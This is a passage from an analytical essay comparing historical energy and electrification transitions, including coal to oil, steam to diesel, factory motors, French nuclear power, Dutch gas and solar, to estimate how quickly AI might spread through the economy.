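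The quick cases arguably don't refute the argument about AI. The diesel locomotive was a better component for an existing railway rather than a fundamental technology. The oil system is a closer parallel to a technology that changes the whole economy, and it took many decades.

### How quick replacements add up to a slow total

The overall transition was slow partly because different users changed at different times. Cars made up half of American road vehicles in 1917. Oil probably came to power half of world shipping in the mid-1930s. The locomotives that replaced steam reached a half share in the United States in 1950 and in the Soviet Union in 1960.

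When groups of users switch fuels at different times, the whole market can take much longer to switch than any one group. Suppose that four equally large groups switch from coal to oil. Oil's share takes 12 years to go from 10% to 90% in each group, and successive groups reach their halfway points 15 years apart. Oil's share of the combined market then takes about 47 years to go from 10% to 90%, about four times as long as in any one group.

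Countries also changed at different times. Car ownership spread early in the United States, after the Second World War in Europe and only after 2000 in China. The world total combines all these countries, so it would have risen slowly even if each one had changed quickly once it began.

Some coal users never switched to oil or gas. Steelmakers still use about a billion tonnes of coal a year to make coke, and many power stations still run on coal. These uses grew with the world economy, and the world got more energy from coal than from oil over the whole twentieth century. Coal production then rose by more than two-thirds between 2000 and 2018, mostly because of China. In 2018, more than half a century after oil overtook coal, oil supplied only about 24% more energy than coal.

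Smil's figure of 50 to 75 years therefore includes both the time that a group of users needs to switch and the gaps between when different groups start. Anyone who applies his figure to AI assumes that AI's uses will begin as far apart as oil's did. Oil's uses began at different times because engineers had to develop the car, the diesel locomotive and the jet engine separately, and each had its own formative phase. The gaps could be much shorter for AI if one system can serve many kinds of work, but they could also be long if each industry has to make its own complementary changes first.

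### Would owners abandon equipment they have paid for?

Existing equipment is another reason Smil gives for slow change. He estimates that the world's coal mines, oil wells, pipelines, refineries and filling stations are worth at least $20 trillion. By his calculation, China alone spent half a trillion dollars between 2001 and 2010 on almost 300 gigawatts of coal-fired power plants. He argues that abandoning all this would be "economically unthinkable" even if renewable energy were free.

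In the sound version of this argument, an owner compares the cost of running the old plant with the full cost of a new one, including construction. What the owner paid for the old plant is irrelevant, because that money is gone whether the plant stays open or closes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old plant costs $20 to run for each unit of electricity, while a new one would cost $5 to run plus $20 in loan repayments. The owner will keep the old plant, although the new one is much cheaper to run. If fuel prices raise the old plant's running cost to $30, the owner saves money by replacing it, even if it opened last year.

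Applied strictly, this rule contradicts Smil's remark about free energy, because an owner who could get the same electricity for nothing would stop buying coal at once. His remark makes sense only if the energy is free at the source but people still have to pay for the power lines, storage and new engines to use it. He may have meant that, but then the cost of the new equipment delays the switch, not the value of the old equipment.

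The $20 trillion figure also overstates the obstacle because equipment wears out. If the equipment lasts 30 years on average, owners must spend about $670 billion a year to keep the stock the same size. Each time they replace something, they compare the full cost of the old technology with the full cost of the new, so past spending gives the old technology no advantage.

Past investment seems to have slowed some transitions. According to Grubler and colleagues, England phased out coal later and more slowly than southern Europe, which had built less of its economy around it. Growing demand also lets old plants stay open alongside new ones. Smil's prediction is most likely to hold for plants like China's, which were young, relatively cheap to run once built, and were needed to meet rising demand.

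But he goes further and writes that no country "will walk away from such investments". The American railways are a counterexample, at least on the scale of an industry. They disposed of 72% of their steam locomotives between 1951 and 1955. If the locomotives had lasted 30 years and their ages had been evenly spread, only about 13% would have worn out in that time.

Their ages were not evenly spread, which weakens the case. *Economic results of diesel electric motive* (Brown, 1961) shows that railways had retired more than twice as many locomotives as they bought in every year since 1922 except during the war. Traffic was declining, and a new locomotive had about double the capacity of the one it replaced. Much of the steam fleet was therefore probably old by 1951, and some of the scrapping would have happened without diesels. But age can't explain all of the scrapping. Railways still relied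 on steam for nearly all freight in 1941, so most of the freight locomotives they bought during the war must have been steam. These were used for less than 20 years, because steam was finished by 1960. White describes steam locomotives as powerful, rugged and reliable, so many of them could presumably have run longer.

Shared equipment may have hastened the end of steam locomotives. A railway with only a few left still had to maintain coaling towers and water tanks for them, so each remaining locomotive became more expensive to run. Shipowners could switch to oil by changing a ship's burners, so their large investment in ships did little to protect the market for coal.

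American power stations provide a more recent test. In 2014 Smil expected gas to take another decade or two to overwhelm coal in the United States, where coal still generated more than a third of the electricity. According to his later figures, gas generated 35% of American electricity in 2018 and coal 27%, after what he calls a "cost-saving switch". These shares don't show how many coal plants their owners retired early, because a plant can lose output without closing. But an owner whose plant stands idle because gas is cheaper has still lost much of the investment.

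## From steam to electricity in factories and homes

Railways could get most of the benefit of diesel locomotives at once by running them on their old track, but factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and leaving everything else in place. The large gains came from rebuilding the factory around the motor, which few manufacturers did before the 1920s, almost forty years after an electric motor first drove factory machinery in 1883. Because electricity is a general-purpose technology, its history is better evidence of how fast such technologies change an economy than the railways' switch to diesel is.

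### The factory before the motor

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) uses engineering journals of the time to reconstruct American manufacturing's switch to electric power. In most factories of the 1870s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts linked the line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran from those down to the machines. Belts also carried power between floors, through holes that let fires spread.

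Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts that drove them. All the shafts turned from morning until night, even if only a few machines were working. Engineers estimated that turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room, and a broken engine could stop the whole factory. Workers also had to tighten the belts and fill the oilers, and a large plant had thousands of oilers.

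### Three ways to use a motor

At first, manufacturers used a large motor to turn the old line shafts and belts, so nothing else inside the building changed. The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in its basement beside the engines they replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. Wires brought the mill cheap hydroelectric power from a dam upriver. Small workshops also saved money by switching to motors, because small steam engines wasted fuel. According to Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, an engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, while a large engine could do it with 1.5 pounds. A big factory with a good steam engine therefore did not have this reason to switch.

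In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. A department could now stop its motor when it had no work, or run overtime without turning the shafts in the rest of the plant. Factories that generated their own electricity typically burned 20 to 25% less coal than before. Many also paid less for fire insurance, because they no longer needed holes in the floors for belts.

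Group drive gave architects some freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a shape that would have been very awkward to power by belt. Within each group, though, the machines still had to line up along a shaft.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor, which eliminated the shafts. It saved more energy than group drive, but energy had never been a large expense. Fuel or electricity for power made up 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a factory's product, and the total cost of driving the machines was probably closer to 5% than 10%. Unit drive also usually cost more to install. Each motor had to meet its machine's maximum load, whereas a motor shared by a group could be sized for the average load because the machines rarely all worked hard at once. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity.

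The main benefit of electric drive was that wires, unlike shafts, could easily reach a machine anywhere in the factory. Manufacturers could place machines in the order the work passed between them, and move one without disturbing the others. Overhead cranes could travel where shafts had hung, roofs could be lighter, and a growing firm could add a building without redesigning its power system. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. At a meeting in 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised reports that factories often produced 20 or 30% more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

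### Working out the turnover time

The census of manufactures recorded the horsepower of equipment in American factories. The shares below come from the series Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Total (million horsepower) | Motors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 4.8% |
| 1904 | 1.5 | 13.0 | 11.6% |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 18.1 | 25.4% |
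| 1914 | 8.4 | 21.6 | 38.9% |
| 1919 | 15.6 | 28.4 | 55.0% |
| 1925 | 25.1 | 34.4 | 73.0% |
| 1929 | 33.8 | 41.1 | 82.3% |
| 1939 | 44.8 | 49.9 | 89.8% |

Between 1904 and 1929 the odds for motors rose about 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.65. The growth rate r is therefore ln 35 / 25, or about 0.14 a year, which gives a turnover time of about 31 years. Motors actually took slightly longer to go from 10% to 90%, from about 1903 to 1939, because growth slowed in the 1930s. They replaced steam and water power about three times as fast as coal spread through the world's fuel supply, but less than half as fast as diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam ones.

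Devine uses the same census data but puts the share of motors in 1929 at 78% instead of 82%. Both shares have the same numerator, 33.8 million horsepower of motors, but the totals differ. Atack and Bateman count all engines, turbines and water wheels, including engines that generated factories' own electricity, but only the motors that ran on purchased electricity. Devine's total of 43.2 million horsepower includes all the motors and the engines that drove machines directly (9.3 million), but not engines that only turned generators.

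Devine's measure is better for this purpose because it counts power once, at the machine. On the other measure, a factory with a 100-horsepower engine powering 120 horsepower of motors would have a motor share of 120%. The choice of measure hardly affects the estimated speed of the transition, since Devine's figures for 1899 and 1929 also give a turnover time of 31 years.

A more serious problem is that horsepower measures a motor's capacity rather than the work it actually did. As unit drive spread, factories installed far more motor capacity for the same work. If each horsepower of capacity did half as much work in 1929 as in 1904 (an invented figure), the turnover time would be about 38 years.

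The stock of old engines also shrank later than the shares suggest. The capacity of steam engines that drove machinery directly fell by only 4% between 1909 and 1919, from 12.0 million to 11.5 million horsepower, while motor capacity more than tripled. The capacity of these steam engines then fell by 40% over the next decade. As on the Soviet railways, the new machines at first supplied extra power, and owners scrapped the old ones in large numbers only later.

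### David's explanation of the delay

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David offered electricity as a precedent. According to David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Observers in 1900 could have made a similar complaint about the effect of dynamos (electric generators) on productivity. Writers on AI now often cite David's precedent, as in the newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

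Devine's productivity figures, which come from the economist John Kendrick, show how late the gains came. The figures below for changes in motors' share use Devine's measure.

| Decade | Rise in motors' share | Change in output per hour worked | Change in output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 20 points | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 28 points | +12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | 25 points | +72% | +52% |

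Electric motors spread slightly more in the 1910s than in the 1920s, but output per hour rose six times as much in the 1920s as in the 1910s. The purchase of motors alone does not explain the surge.

One of David's three reasons for the delay is that cheap electricity came late. In 1909, 64% of motor capacity ran on electricity that factories generated themselves, so most manufacturers that electrified had to buy a generator as well as motors, and often kept a steam engine to turn it. Steam turbines and long-distance transmission then made large power stations much cheaper than small ones. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add a political cause. Once utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments, investors could finance companies that ran whole regional networks. Electricity prices fell substantially in real terms from about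 1914 to 1917, and by 1919 purchased power ran 57% of motor capacity.

Old multi-storey mills full of shafts could also go on working for decades. Devine found that few manufacturers would write off equipment early, and that utilities sold their services more easily to firms putting up new buildings. A shoe factory in Maine turned its line shafts with electric motors until 1962.

Finally, engineers had to learn to design factories without shafts, and toolmakers had to redesign their machines. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Alternating-current motors were cheap, simple and suited to the new power networks, but they ran at a fixed speed, so they were of limited use until manufacturers had more specialised machines that did not need to change speed much. Good advice was so scarce that in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began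 lending motors to manufacturers and installing them for free. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argues from such cases that the complementary changes a general-purpose technology needs usually take decades to put in place.

### Capital and organisation

The first two reasons concern capital. Building power stations and new factories took money, and there was little reason to spend it while the old plant was cheap to run. The third concerns knowledge and organisation, which would have taken time to develop even if money had been plentiful. The reasons overlapped because the best layout usually needed a long, single-storey building, and few owners could reorganise fully without constructing one.

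The sources of the gains are easier to separate than the causes of the delays. Output per unit of capital rose by 52% in the 1920s after falling for decades, which would not be expected if factories had produced more only because they had more equipment per worker. David and Wright find that the amount of capital needed per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during the 1920s, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Part of this improvement came from needing less equipment, since unit drive eliminated heavy shafts and the walls that held them up. The rest came from using equipment better, as materials moved through the plant faster and a fault in one department no longer stopped the others.

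Electricity accounted for only part of the reorganisation. David and Wright now consider a purely technological explanation of the 1920s inadequate and give equal weight to the labour market. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted immigration on this scale, and legislation in the 1920s ended it. Relative to general prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, so employers had much stronger reasons to save labour, hire carefully and keep the workers they had. Moving assembly lines spread at the same time, partly because Henry Ford's company let others study its methods.

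Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause must have been broad. Electrification and more expensive labour fit that pattern equally well. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, reports that earlier studies, including David's, credited electrification with between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929. Those studies used national or industry totals, which make it hard to separate two causes that acted at the same time.

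### A test with individual factories

The census's original returns for these years no longer exist, so Damron used yearly reports on individual plants published by North Carolina's Department of Labor and Printing. The first dataset covers 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926 and records their power sources, workers and spindles, and from 1912 the value of their output. The second has 15,738 yearly records from plants in other industries between 1915 and 1926.

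Only 5% of the North Carolina mills used any electricity in 1905, and 83% did in 1926. This implies a turnover time of about 20 years, compared with 31 nationally. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a mill with one motor and a large steam engine counts as electrified. The state's textile industry was also young and growing, and the great majority of new mills after 1915 opened with electricity. In 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in the state's cotton mills, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

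Damron compared each mill before and after it electrified, and adjusted for changes that affected all mills in the same year. Comparing electrified mills with the others could have been misleading, because well-run mills might have been both more productive and quicker to electrify. Output per worker rose by about 10%, and total factor productivity, which is output after allowing for the amounts of labour, equipment and power used, rose by about 9%. Mills that electrified had not been more productive beforehand, which makes bias from well-run mills electrifying sooner less likely. The results could still be distorted if a mill changed managers at the same time as it electrified.

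Because the two gains are so close, extra equipment and power explain little of the improvement. Mills added about 7% more spindles per worker, but they were no more likely to run night shifts or switch to better cloth. Damron attributes the improvement, by elimination, to better arrangement of the machines. In a separate comparison, mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills with none, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water had no clear advantage. This fits what David's account predicts when a motor is added to an old system. However, the comparison did not track the same mills over time, so it may partly reflect which firms could afford to convert fully.

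Electrification raised wages by about 4.5% for the best-paid men in a mill and about 3% for the best-paid women, but had no measurable effect on the lowest wages. One likely reason is that a better layout reduced the need for unskilled workers to carry materials.

In other industries the differences were larger, but they shrank under stricter comparison. The coefficients in Damron's tables imply that electrified plants paid 48% more per worker and produced 72% more per worker than other plants in the same industry and year. (The article's text instead gives 16% and 30%.) Damron followed 1,140 plants from 1915 to 1920, and a before-and-after comparison of linked plants puts the gains at about 17% for wages and 25% for output per worker. Most of the raw difference therefore came from the kinds of plants that electrified, or from new plants designed for electricity, rather than from conversion.

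The records also show what held factories back. Steam-powered mills were more likely to electrify than water-powered ones, whose power cost almost nothing once the wheel was in place. Plants within 30 km of a hydroelectric station were more likely to use electricity than those farther away. Corporations were well ahead of partnerships and sole owners in adopting electricity, mostly because they had more capital. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 had no electricity, and several of those had bought an old factory or were in towns where no other mill had electricity. These findings support the parts of David's account that concern old plants and access to power.

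### Doubts about the timing

The plant-level gains look too small to explain the 72% national increase in output per hour. Suppose that the motors' share of horsepower roughly equals the share of production in electrified factories. That share rose by 25 points in the 1920s. If each newly electrified factory produced 10% more per worker, as the cotton mills did, average output per worker would have risen by about 2.5%. If the gain was instead 25%, as in linked plants in other industries, the average would have risen by about 6%.

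First-time electrification can therefore account for only a small part of the surge. Electricity could still have caused much more of it if factories that already had motors later adopted unit drive, or if new plants gained far more than converted ones. The North Carolina reports do not record how mills arranged their motors, so they cannot show whether this happened. Crediting electricity with half of the surge requires assuming that reorganisation was very productive and would not have happened without unit drive.

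The evidence for when unit drive spread is thin. No one collected comprehensive figures, so Devine infers the date from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities. In 1926 a General Electric engineer judged that individual motors seemed to predominate in newly installed equipment. Factories would still have had older equipment in use, so many machines, perhaps most, were probably still running from shafts that year, when the productivity surge was already several years old.

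Unit drive needs much more motor capacity, so horsepower figures give a partial check on Devine's date. Total horsepower per unit of capital barely changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by 36% in the 1920s and by another 36% between 1929 and 1937. The rise in the 1920s supports Devine's date. The later rise suggests that the change was far from complete in 1929, though part of that rise occurred because the capital stock shrank during the Depression.

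Manufacturers also probably learned what motors were good for before the 1920s. Crocker's reports date from 1901, and by 1904 most observers expected individual motors to drive nearly all large tools eventually. Damron finds the long delay more puzzling because the gains were so large, and looks for an explanation in the cost of adoption. North Carolina's new mills were nearly all electric before the national surge began, so builders there already knew how to design some kind of electric mill. For cotton, at least, old buildings and missing power lines seem to have delayed electrification more than a lack of knowledge did. Toolmakers were slower, and a 1928 textbook still described only a "trend" towards building the motor into the machine.

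### Electric light

Lighting is usually cited as the fast case, with electricity taking 80% of American lighting within 25 years. For homes, that figure is plausible if the count starts around 1900, but not if it starts in 1882, when Thomas Edison began selling electricity. In 1899 only 3% of American homes, and 8% of homes in towns, had electric light, according to David. Homes then took roughly two decades to reach 50%, which implies a turnover time of about 25 years. On that curve, going from 5% to 80% also takes about 25 years. Factory motors took about 29 years to cover the same range, so by this measure lighting spread only slightly faster.

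Homes and factories differed much more in when users benefited. A household got the full benefit of an electric lamp on the first evening, because the lamp did the same job in the same room as the old one, and nobody had to rearrange the room or change their habits to use it. Electric light was also cleaner and safer than gas. A shopkeeper could wire one room and wire the rest later. Factory owners who bought a motor might have to wait many years for the largest part of its benefit, until they put up a new building.

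Lighting also had the advantage of coming first. Edison's company built its stations for lamps, and some firms bought generators for lighting before they had any use for motors. The company then promoted motors because they used electricity in the daytime, when few people needed light and the generators had spare capacity. Motors depended on a supply system that lighting had helped to pay for.

The lamp was simple, but homes still needed a wire from a power station to use it. Damron notes that in 1930, nearly half a century after Edison's first sales, only 10% of American farms had electricity.

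## National energy transitions that took less than a generation

Factory motors and electric lamps spread because thousands of individual owners bought them. In some later transitions, a government or national company made the main decisions for a whole country, and the change took years rather than decades. Sovacool's *How long will it take?* (2016) uses recent evidence to challenge the view that energy transitions are always slow. His ten cases are five kinds of equipment, such as stoves and lamps, and five changes in the energy supply of a country or province. By his count, nine of them took between 1 and 16 years to go from 1% to 25% of their market, and the tenth, coal power in Ontario, fell from 25% to zero in 11 years.

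| Case | Period | Sovacool's duration (years) | Shares he reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, efficient ballasts (current regulators) for office lamps | 1991–2000 | 7 | about 10% in 1996, almost 70% in 2000 |
| China, improved cookstoves | 1983–1998 | 8 | under 1% in 1982, over 80% in 1998 |
| Indonesia, gas stoves | 2007–2010 | 3 | 5% in 2007, 67% in 2009 |
| Brazil, flex-fuel cars | 2004–2009 | 1 | 17% of sales in 2004, 90% in 2009 |
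| United States, home air conditioning | 1947–1970 | 16 | 12% in 1960, 36% in 1970 |
| Kuwait, oil | 1946–1955 | 2 | negligible in 1946, over 90% in 1950 |
| Netherlands, natural gas | 1959–1971 | 10 | under 2% in 1959, 50% in 1971 |
| France, nuclear electricity | 1974–1982 | 11 | 4% in 1970, almost 40% in 1982 |
| Denmark, combined heat and power | 1976–1981 | 3 | "trivial" in 1970, 61% of electricity in 2010 |
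| Ontario, end of coal power | 2003–2014 | 11 | 25% in 2003, zero in 2014 |

The 1% starting point is nominal, as Sovacool seems to count from the launch of a product or programme, whatever its share was by then. Indonesia already had gas stoves in about 5% of homes, and flex-fuel cars took 17% of Brazilian sales in their first year. The 11 years given for France don't match the eight-year period beside them, and probably run from 1970. Denmark's rapid change was in power station fuel, which went from 90% oil to 95% coal in five years. Combined heat and power, which uses a power station's waste heat to warm buildings, grew over several decades.

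Sovacool says that the ten transitions affected almost a billion people. Stoves in China and Indonesia account for more than 80% of that total. Some of his figures are too high. For example, he counts 72.8 million people in France, which had about 55 million at the time.

### French nuclear power

France's nuclear programme is the hardest case to dismiss, because reactors are expensive, complicated and long-lived. In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, Grubler (2009) considers the programme the most successful expansion of a complex, capital-intensive technology in the recent history of industrialised countries.

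France made its main nuclear choices before the oil crisis. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned electricity company, wanted large American reactors, while the French atomic energy commission wanted to keep its own design. EDF won in 1970 and over the next three years ordered six reactors under licence from the American company Westinghouse. It could do so partly because it was independent enough to resist direction by the finance ministry, as LSE's *Pricing power* (2023) explains. PEON, a government advisory commission that brought the nuclear interests together, drew up plans for a much larger programme.

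Oil prices then quadrupled. On 6 March 1974, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan for 80 nuclear plants within a decade and 170 by the end of the century, according to The Economist's *If nuclear power had taken off*. The first step was to order about 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years. Public opposition grew between 1975 and 1977 but had no real effect on the programme. France built 58 reactors of the American type and its French successors, far fewer than Messmer had planned.

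Nuclear power supplied 4% of French electricity in 1970, 10% in 1978 and almost 40% in 1982. The last two figures imply a turnover time of about ten years if the curve continues to 100%, or nine years if it levels off at 80%, roughly nuclear power's share by 2000. Counting from 1970 instead gives about 19 years. Starting from 1978 better measures how fast the new reactors spread, because the first of them did not supply the grid until 1977 and the earlier electricity came mostly from the abandoned French design. But a planner would also have to allow for construction, which averaged between five and six years for the first 34 reactors.

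Fraysse finds in *How did France revolutionise its energy mix in the 1970s?* that EDF paid with money borrowed from private lenders, with the state's backing, and that it borrowed abroad, mostly in America. Its debt passed 100 billion francs in 1980 or 1981 and reached about 230 billion by the end of the decade.

EDF had to commit this money before anyone knew how much electricity France would need. In 1973 PEON expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but it used 430. By 1983, when 32 reactors supplied nearly 40% of the country's electricity, France had more energy than it could use and was building 27 more reactors, according to the newspaper report *Glut of energy embarrasses France*. The Socialists had won power in 1981 promising to curb the programme, but they only cut new construction from nine reactors to six over two years. The real cost per kilowatt more than tripled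 between the first generation of reactors and the last, whose four reactors each took over ten years to build. Central control made the expansion fast but also kept orders going after demand had slowed.

In the United States, where France's reactor design originated, nuclear power took 38 years to reach 20% of electricity, in 1995. It took longer than in France partly because the 38 years include early development that France could largely skip by buying a licence. The American figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long a country needs to expand nuclear power once the reactors work.

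### Dutch natural gas

The Netherlands discovered a giant gas field at Groningen in 1959. At the time, coal supplied about 55% of the country's primary energy and oil 43%. Gas deliveries from Groningen began in late 1964, and gas reached 5% of primary energy by December 1965 and 50% by 1971.

The turnover time is about nine years if the curve continues to 100%. But gas still supplied only 45% in 2010, so a share of one half may have been close to the maximum. If so, the transition was nearly complete after six years of rapid growth. Sovacool's ten years run from the discovery to about 1969, and the field delivered no gas for about the first half of that period.

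In December 1965 the Dutch government decided to close all the coal mines in the province of Limburg within a decade. The closures would eliminate about 75,000 mining-related jobs and affect more than 200,000 people. The state retrained miners, subsidised new industries and moved some of its activities from the capital to the regions hit hardest. It also offered the state mining company, Staatsmijnen, a share in the Groningen gas field.

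Roberts, Geels and colleagues (2018), in *The Politics of Accelerating Low-Carbon Transitions*, note that Dutch coal was already in trouble, and that the government further weakened resistance to the switch to gas by giving coal companies important positions in the gas industry. Access to gas alone would probably not have been enough. Sovacool, citing Smil, says that Britain had the same access but did not manage a comparable change.

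### Indonesian cooking gas

In 2007 Indonesia had about 3 million liquefied petroleum gas stoves for 65 million households. By 2009 it had 43.3 million, enough for two-thirds of households, which implies a turnover time of three or four years.

Vice President Jusuf Kalla led the programme, and the government paid for it. Each household could get a free package containing a single-burner stove, a hose, a regulator and a full three-kilogram cylinder. The government also subsidised the gas, built terminals to distribute it and cut the subsidy for kerosene, the fuel the programme aimed to replace. In six provinces, including Jakarta, it ended the kerosene subsidy.

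The government therefore gave the stoves away and made the old fuel more expensive at the same time. Grubler and colleagues contrast this with electric cars in California, where buyers had to pay for a Tesla and had few places to charge it. The Indonesian figures also measure how many homes had a gas stove, which is easier to change than how people cook. A family that accepted a free stove could keep using its old one as well.

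### Are these cases too easy?

Grubler and colleagues accept that these transitions were quick but argue that most had advantages that a transition of the whole energy system would lack. Kuwait had only about 280,000 people and one of the largest oilfields in the world. The Netherlands, Denmark and Ontario were also small markets, and technologies have usually taken longer to spread through larger ones. Stoves, ballasts and flex-fuel cars replaced similar devices without requiring many other changes. Other countries had often done the early development, so adopters could start with a product that already worked.

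Whether this last advantage disqualifies a case depends on the forecast. Sovacool's cases are useful for estimating how fast a proven technology can spread in one country, because that estimate should leave out the technology's formative phase. They are misleading for estimating how long a new invention will take to transform the world, which should include that phase.

The size objection is weaker for the stove programmes, which reached hundreds of millions of people, although they were simple substitutions. Sovacool's list of successes also leaves out India. Grubler and colleagues point out that India had made no comparable change by 2016, despite many attempts.

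Brazil's transition to flex-fuel cars took one year only if measured by sales. Flex-fuel models made up only 40% of registered cars in 2010, so they must have taken several years to reach 25% of the cars on the road. That was still fast, but drivers could fill the cars with petrol alone, and Brazil had been promoting ethanol since 1975.

France fits the reply less well. Grubler and colleagues attribute the speed of its transition to well-coordinated policies and institutions, and they class nuclear power as a single technology that entered an existing system. Users could keep the same wires and appliances. But the change went far beyond swapping one device for another, because France also had to build industries for reactor components and nuclear fuel, including an enrichment plant that would eventually use the entire output of three reactors.

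### Does the 25% threshold halve the durations?

Grubler and colleagues double Sovacool's durations to make them comparable with studies that measure to 50%, which gives a range of 6 to 32 years, excluding Brazil and Kuwait. Doubling overcorrects by an amount that depends on the starting share.

| Starting share | Time to 25% as a fraction of time to 50% | Multiply by this to estimate time to 50% |
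|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 1.31 |
| 2% | 72% | 1.39 |
| 5% | 63% | 1.59 |
| 10% | 50% | 2.00 |

Under logistic growth from a 10% share, reaching 50% takes exactly twice as long as reaching 25%, because the odds must rise ninefold instead of threefold and ln 9 is twice ln 3. But Sovacool's stated starting share is 1%, as Grubler and colleagues say later in their reply. With that start, their range becomes roughly 4 to 21 years. Some of his cases actually began at 4% or 5%, which calls for a larger correction, though still less than doubling.

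Two of the cases confirm that doubling overestimates the time needed to reach a 50% share. It gives a date of 1979 for Dutch gas, which had reached that share by 1971. It gives 16 years for improved Chinese stoves, which reached more than 80% of the market in about that time.

The correction also does little to close the gap between the two sets of cases. Grubler and colleagues compare their doubled range with 47 to 69 years for transitions in twentieth-century western European economies, but even the slowest of Sovacool's cases took only 32 years by their figure. The difference in speed must come mainly from what was changing and where, so their other objections matter more than the threshold.

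### Sovacool's response

Sovacool and Geels (2017), in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, answer their critics by distinguishing how fast different parts of an energy system change at different scales. They also argue for more attention to what accelerates diffusion, such as rapid cost changes and technological improvements, which shifts the debate from whether fast transitions are possible to what causes them.

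Sovacool (2017) maintained in a lecture, *Fast-tracking the energy transition*, that history contains many fast transitions, but he also showed Grubler and colleagues' chart of diffusion times rising with market size. He advised his audience to check the definitions and data behind any claim about speed, and called history "instructive but not necessarily predictive". One of his reasons for expecting faster change was that nobody consciously governed past transitions, whereas many governments and companies are now trying to direct the move to low-carbon energy. His claim about past transitions may be true of the world's shifts to coal and oil, but it is clearly false of France's move to nuclear reactors, the Netherlands' move to gas and Indonesia's change of cooking stoves.

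Sovacool had already limited his claim in 2016, when he wrote that the experience of Denmark or Kuwait might be relevant to similar countries but less so to India or Nigeria. In *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions*, Sovacool, Geels and colleagues (2025) assume that several such transitions are speeding up and examine the economic, technical, political and cultural reasons.

Despite the criticism, the French case is still evidence that a capital-intensive system can change quickly when the technology is proven and one body coordinates the investment. It does not show that other countries could easily do the same. Grubler doubts that even France could repeat the transition, because it depended on an unusual concentration of authority and engineering skill.

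In the argument about AI, France's shift to nuclear power is evidence against the weaker claim that transitions are slow wherever they need costly, long-lived equipment. It is much less useful as evidence against the stronger claim about fundamental technologies, because a reactor supplies the same current as the oil-fired station it replaces, so French factories and households did not have to reorganise anything to use it.

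## Solar panels and batteries

France could build reactors quickly because one state company planned and borrowed for the whole country. Solar power has grown through a vast number of separate purchases, many by households, so it tests whether costly, long-lived equipment can spread fast without such a coordinator. It also tests a forecast Smil made in Scientific American in 2014. He wrote that renewables were "not taking off any faster than the other new fuels once did", and he saw no technical or financial reason to expect them to speed up.

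### Two measures of solar's share

Solar panels generated 256 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2015 and 2,778 in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an annual survey by an energy think tank. Output grew by 30% in 2025. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts solar at 8.7% of the world's electricity, slightly ahead of wind and almost level with nuclear power.

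Solar's share of primary energy is far smaller, at about 1.7%. Its 2,778 TWh equals 10 exajoules (EJ), out of a total energy supply of more than 600 EJ. One reason is that electricity makes up only about 22% of the energy that reaches users, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026). Most of the rest is fuel that people burn in engines, boilers and furnaces.

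The other reason is that primary energy, by convention, includes waste heat. A coal plant turns only about a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, so a unit of electricity from coal counts as about three units of primary energy, while a unit from solar counts as one. The Energy Institute used to correct for this with the "substitution method", which counts the fuel that a fossil-fired plant would have burned to generate the same electricity. This multiplies solar's contribution by about 2.5 (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026, *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*). Adjusting wind and hydroelectricity in the same way raises the world total to roughly 650 EJ.

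| Solar as a share of, in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 8.7% |
| Primary energy, substitution method | about 4% |
| Energy that reaches users | about 2% |
| Primary energy, current method | about 1.7% |

The substitution method gives the fairest comparison with coal's rise, because it measures how much fuel solar can replace. *How predictable is technological progress?*, a 2015 paper on forecasting costs, reports that solar supplied about 0.22% of primary energy in 2014, when the older method was in use. Growth from 0.22% to about 4% in 11 years implies a turnover time of about 17 years. The same gain takes nearly 60 years on the curve that fits coal's rise.

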